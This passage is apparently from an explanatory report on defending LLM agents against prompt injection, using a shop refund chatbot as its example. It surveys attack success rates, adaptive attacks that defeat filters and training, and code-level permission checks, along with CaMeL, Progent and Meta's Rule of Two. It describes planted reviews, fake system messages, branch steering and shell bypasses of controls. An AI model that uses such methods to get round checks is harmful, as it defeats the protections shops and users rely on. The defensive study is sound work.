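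Both groups reported that their methods improved resistance to injected instructions more than ordinary fine-tuning did. ASIDE improved resistance even without training on attacks. But a model can still learn to give the marks little weight, as it can with tags, and a sentence that sounds like the developer wrote it will still sound that way after a rotation. Only the AI company could add such marks to the model the shop rents.

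### Recognising roles or remembering attacks

Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injected command in only two ways. One is *role perception*, where the model detects that the command comes from a web page and ignores it however it is worded. The other is *attack memorisation*, where the model matches the command to a pattern from training, such as a request to upload a file of secrets. They conclude that current models rely on memorisation.

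They cite the fact that models score almost perfectly on benchmarks while human attackers who adapt still succeed. They also cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, in which models detected injections through shallow cues such as matching words. They also found support for the conclusion in their own probe results, where a user's style outweighed a tool tag in all four models.

If they are right, more training on attacks will have drawbacks as well as limits. A model that can't distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation has to treat both as suspect, which makes its reasoning a poorer guide to what it will do. A model that blocks any upload that looks dangerous will block some that the user wants. Ye and colleagues object that this replaces the user's authority with the model's own judgement.

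The results on unfamiliar attacks count against a narrow version of this theory, in which models memorise only particular phrases. Wallace and colleagues left whole categories of attack out of their training and still saw improvement on them. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini-R also became more robust to a type of attack it hadn't been trained on, in which the user adds a fake system message.

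But such a model might have learned to treat any text that claims authority as suspect, without tracking where the text came from. It might also compare each command with its task and reject anything that doesn't serve it. Neither strategy is role perception or memorisation, so those two may not be the only explanations. Behaviour alone can't show which of these a model has learned, because all of them would lead it to refuse the same attacks.

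Researchers could test the theory by running role probes on a model before and after hierarchy training. If the probes then classified text in a user's style as tool output whenever it had a tool tag, and the model also resisted new kinds of attack, that would be strong evidence that training can teach role perception. If the model resisted new attacks but the probes showed as much role confusion as before, Ye and colleagues would be wrong that robust defence requires role perception. Outsiders can't probe GPT-5-Mini-R, which OpenAI describes as an internal model, but the company has published the training tasks, so others could use them on an open-weight model.

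Role embeddings partly address the problem Ye and colleagues raise. ASIDE brings an improvement without training on attacks, so the gain can't come from memorizing them. This suggests that a clearer signal of where text comes from helps by itself. It's unclear whether that signal would still work against text written to sound like another role, but the same probes could help answer this. If they showed that style still outweighed the embedding, the added signal would have failed for the same reason as the tags.

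### Why a low success rate is not a boundary

If 2 per cent of attempts to get an improper refund succeed, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The next table applies the same formula to the failure rates that OpenAI's two recent models had on direct attacks.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
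| 2% | 87% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% (GPT-6 Astra) | 1% | 10% | 63% |

At Astra's rate, a customer typing by hand would probably give up, but an attacker with a program that sends messages all day might not, unless the shop limited how many it accepted.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, some rules are much easier to break than others. If 2 of a shop's 100 rules could always be broken and the other 98 never could, the average success rate would still be 2 per cent. But a customer who wanted to break one particular rule, chosen at random, would have only a 2 per cent chance of ever succeeding, however often he tried. When the chance varies between targets, putting the average into the formula overstates the risk to a typical target.

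Guo and colleagues measured both rates when they hired 127 people to attack their models. The attackers could refine their messages, and those who broke a given target shared a bounty, usually $510. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the average number of attempts and the success rate per attempt.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks with a success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
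|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.84 | 1.5% | 36.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52.39 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 19% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor | 43.08 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 8% |

The prediction is close for the original model but too high for GPT-5-Mini-R, probably because its remaining failures were concentrated in fewer tasks or came from fewer attackers. The training cut the success rate per attempt by almost three-quarters, but people still succeeded at more than one in nine tasks.

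The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against a fixed copy of GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacker's success rate started low and rose during training, so an average over the early attempts would have underestimated its later success. A monitor that checked the replies made the attacker improve much more slowly.

Test results also depend on which attacks are used. Astra scored 99.79 per cent on OpenAI's internal test of attacks delivered through third-party content. Gray Swan, the company behind the agent competitions, tested it on 1,810 attacks of the same kind, selected from its 2026 contests. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 per cent chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts at a scenario, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

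The shop could limit each customer to ten attempts. With a 2 per cent chance per attempt, each customer's chance of succeeding at least once would fall to about 18 per cent. But ten customers with ten attempts each would together have the same 87 per cent chance as one customer with a hundred. If one of them found a message that worked and posted it online, the next customer's chance could be much higher than 2 per cent.

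## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A limit on attempts only slows an attacker down, so the shop also needs checks in the code that runs tool calls. To choose those checks, the developer can assume that a customer has completely deceived the model and ask what the application would then let the customer do. Some designs remain secure under that assumption, but others, including some of the most elaborate, trust the customer and guard only against content planted by third parties, such as a hostile product review.

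### Filters and training against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences that rely on prompts, training or detection, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power.

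Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a common benchmark of agent tasks and planted attacks. Repeating the user's request after untrusted text kept the success rate of AgentDojo's own attacks as low as 1 per cent, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained with a successor to the SecAlign method, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 per cent. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Three of the four attack-detection filters failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

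The shop's customers would probably do worse than the attackers in these tests. The automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer wouldn't see, and most of the prompt injection tests used planted content. The results also don't rule out that better training could help. Nasr and colleagues note that training made image-recognition systems meaningfully robust only when the attacks kept adapting during the training, which is close to what Guo and colleagues later did with GPT-5-Mini-R. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

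### Permissions for a deceived model

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that nobody can remove this weakness from a language model. He advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and to assume that, at worst, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the tools would allow. For the shop, that means imagining a web page on which any customer can call `find_order` and `refund_order` with any arguments.

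| Control | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run lookups with the customer's own credential | Reading strangers' orders | Misuse of the customer's own orders by a planted review |
| Take identity from the login | False claims to be someone else | Use of a stolen login |
| Offer only the functions this customer may use | Calls to staff functions | Misuse of the other functions |
| Check arguments in code | Refunds that are too large or on the wrong order | Lies that the shop's records can't expose |
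| Treat model output as untrusted | Attackers' database commands and scripts | Misleading text that a reader believes |
| Require confirmation from someone other than the attacker | Harmful acts that pass the automatic checks | Careless approval |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how to delegate a credential. When a task begins, the system issues a token that records who asked for the task and what it permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower, short-lived credential that works only for a particular service and action. The software keeps the credential outside the text the model reads, so the model can't leak it, and the service checks permissions again when the request arrives. If something goes wrong, the company has to stop the task and revoke the credential separately, because a token may remain valid after the task ends.

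When identity comes from the login, the model supplies only an order number to `find_order`, and the application code adds the customer's identity. The visitor who fooled Pedro and colleagues' chatbot by claiming to be another user would gain nothing from that claim. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach for a furniture shop's chatbot. To keep a customer from returning someone else's order, the shop can ask for the customer's credentials when they request a return, or block access to other customers' data throughout the session.

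When the user is a customer, the code leaves the descriptions of staff functions out of the sequence. It must also reject calls to functions it didn't offer, because the model can still write their names.

The argument checks need some care. Suppose that customer *c* asks for a refund of *a* pounds on order *o*, and the shop has already refunded *r* pounds on that order. The code should pay only if

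owner(*o*) = *c*, *o* is late, *a* > 0, and *r* + *a* ≤ 40.

Without *r*, a customer could collect £400 in ten refunds of £40. The code must also check the total and record the refund in a single database operation, because otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass. A customer can still lie about a parcel that the courier has wrongly marked as late, but he could tell the same lie to a member of staff.

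The developer can write database queries in advance and let the model supply only values, which the database never treats as commands, unless the model has to write whole queries. The code should convert the model's output before sending it to a browser, so that the browser displays any script as text. It should also block images from unknown addresses, because the browser's request for an image can carry private data to an attacker.

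Rejected tool calls are worth recording because, as David C points out, attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their failed calls can reveal it early. If a customer's conversations produce ten rejected refunds in an hour, the shop has lost no money but has good reason to review the account.

Official standards for agents are less settled than these controls. OpenAI's guide cites OWASP's separate 2026 list of risks for agents and an AI Agent Standards Initiative from the US standards institute NIST and its AI centre, CAISI. It also cites a proposal for how agents should prove their identity and permissions, but this is still an individual draft, not an internet standard.

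### Who confirms an action

A confirmation step only helps if the person who confirms isn't the attacker. If a planted review causes the assistant to request a refund, the customer can notice and refuse. But if the customer is the one trying to get £400, he will confirm the request, so the shop's staff have to decide instead.

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers what a proposed action would change and where it would send anything. The application code should take these details from the tool call, because a manipulated model might describe a £400 refund as £40. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends that sensitive tools offer a preview and a way to undo the action.

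Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Suppose the shop's staff had to approve 300 refunds a day and one request in a thousand was fraudulent. They would see a fraudulent request about once every three days. They would be more likely to notice it if the code handled refunds of up to £40 and sent them only the exceptions.

### Six design patterns

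Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger harmful actions after the agent reads it. They treat attacks by users and by third parties as the same problem, but most of their patterns address only attacks by third parties.

| Pattern | How it works | Against planted content | Against a hostile user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Strong | Limits him to the listed actions |
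| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Stops new calls, but not altered arguments | None |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Confines a bad document to its own answer | None |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Stops new calls, but not false answers | None |
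| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside data | Stops new calls, but not false values | None |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Not its purpose | Keeps his wording out of later steps |

With an action selector, the shop's model might choose between showing the customer's last order and opening the refund page. A hostile customer can choose any action on the list, so the code behind each action still has to check that he is permitted to take it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that this design blocks legitimate requests that the developers didn't foresee.

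Their example of context minimisation is a car dealer's chatbot. A customer asks for a quote and tries to talk the model into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search for current offers, and the software then deletes the customer's message. When the model writes its reply, its input includes the offers but not the argument for a discount. The customer can still influence the search, so the database needs its own limits.

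The shop still needs its permission checks alongside these patterns, because a model that follows plan-then-execute can plan a £400 refund as easily as a £40 one if the customer asks for it.

### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions published CaMeL, a system that combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the untrusted data that the plan will handle. A quarantined model reads that data but has no access to tools. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

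Suppose the customer waiting for order 5512 asks the shop's assistant to refund £30 if the reviews report that the kettle leaks. The plan might look like this:

```
reviews = read_reviews("kettle")
leaks = ask_quarantined_model("Do these report leaks?", reviews)
if leaks:
    refund_order(5512, 30)
```

A planted review containing an instruction to refund every order cannot change the plan, because the privileged model has already written it. The review may affect the quarantined model's answer, but that model can only return an answer, which the interpreter stores in `leaks`.

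The interpreter labels each value with a *capability*, which records where the value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. A shop could use a policy to stop the assistant from emailing a customer's address to a recipient whose name came from a review.

Nikolaou and colleagues use a simpler set of origin labels in CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL. The labels rank sources from trusted to untrusted in the order

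trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model.

A value computed from several others takes the highest label among them. If the code combines a trusted price with a discount that the quarantined model found in a review, the result counts as output from the quarantined model, and a policy can reject a payment of that amount.

Even so, a false review could make the quarantined model answer that the kettle leaks, and the interpreter would make the refund. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering*, because the attacker chooses between branches of a legitimate plan. The labels on the refund look harmless because the order number and amount came from the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a formal model to show that labels that track data, but not the decisions the data affects, are not enough for every plan.

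CaMeL offers much less protection against a hostile customer, because its threat model assumes the user's request is trustworthy. If he asks for £400, the privileged model can write `refund_order(5512, 400)`. Under CaMeLoT's rules, a number written directly into the plan counts as trusted, even if the model copied it from the customer's message. The developer could write a policy that rejects amounts above £40, since policies receive the arguments as well as the labels. That would work, but she could put the same check in `refund_order` without CaMeL.

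*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies trust in the first prompt as one of the system's main gaps and proposes filtering prompts. A filter would catch some hostile requests, but it is the kind of defence that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Trusting the user can fail even when the user is honest, if someone tricks them into pasting hostile text into the message box.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise the results that CaMeL's developers reported on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Allowing for the tasks it failed, the cost per completed task was roughly

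2.8 × 84 / 77 ≈ 3.1

times that of the undefended agent. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels in it, and they made no attempt to stop planted text from producing a misleading summary.

CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, then tests the map against rules such as "no refund before approval". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model can revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

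### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta offers a simpler test that a developer can apply without building a new kind of agent. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change things or communicate externally

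The shop's assistant has all three, because it reads messages and reviews from strangers, looks up orders and pays refunds. The shop could have staff approve every refund, so that the assistant could no longer act alone. The shop can hardly give up [A], since answering strangers is the assistant's job.

Meta designed the rule mainly to protect an agent's user from other people, and it works less well against a hostile user. One of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that can read private information but needs a person's confirmation before it books anything. Meta classes it as [AB] even though it answers its user, so replies to the user evidently don't count as external communication. A shop assistant with the same classification could show a customer other people's orders and still comply with the rule. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't cover excessive privileges and tells developers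 to limit those as well.

The blog post from the NCSC presents a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If it has read text from several people, the natural reading is that it keeps only the rights they all share:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ.

This covers both kinds of attacker. After reading a customer's message, the assistant can do only what the customer could. After also reading a stranger's review, it can't look up the customer's order, because the stranger has no right to see it. Narisetty and colleagues trace the principle to Biba's 1977 security model, in which a program that reads less trusted data loses the right to change more trusted data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the proposal's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities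 of AI agents".

### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL's losses on AgentDojo are modest because a model can plan most of its tasks in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included third-party instructions that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks and let no attacks succeed, with every model tested. It adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each new set of tasks, so the result reflects this setup work as well as CaMeL's fixed plans.

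Progent, another defence, checks each tool call against a list of permissions and can be added to an existing agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, tested it on part of AgentDojo with a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the success rate of planted attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, though the researchers tried only one kind and acknowledge that it may have been weak. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

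Progent has the same weakness against hostile users as CaMeL if a model writes its permissions. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) explains that Progent derives these permissions from the user's request, which is treated as trusted. A customer who asks for £400 would then influence the rule that decides whether he gets it. The shop's developer could avoid this by writing the permissions herself, which is practical for three functions. Li and colleagues found that Progent became much less useful with larger sets of tools, because accurate permissions were harder to assign.

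Human approval recovers only some of the lost usefulness. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on the authority that agents pass to one another. The limits still reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved actions that needed only approval. A simulated person doesn't get tired or keep anyone waiting, so the loss would probably be larger in a real company.

The shop loses little from these restrictions because its customers want a few predictable things. General tools are much harder to restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that organises a user's files through a shell. If the developer permits only fixed commands, the assistant loses most of its ability to understand loosely worded searches. Commands that are harmless on their own can also do damage together. For example, an assistant that can only find and move files could still put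 private documents in a public folder. Twenty permitted commands can form 3.2 million (20⁵) sequences of five, before counting the files each command could act on. Nobody can review them all in advance, and asking the user to approve each command won't help if the user can't understand it.

OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass controls placed on other tools. For instance, if the agent could use a shell to contact the payment service directly, a £40 check in `refund_order` would no longer limit its refunds. The payment service would need to enforce the limit itself, and the developer would have to run the shell in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. Inside the sandbox, a deceived agent can still delete or alter the files it needs for its task, so the developer should give it copies.
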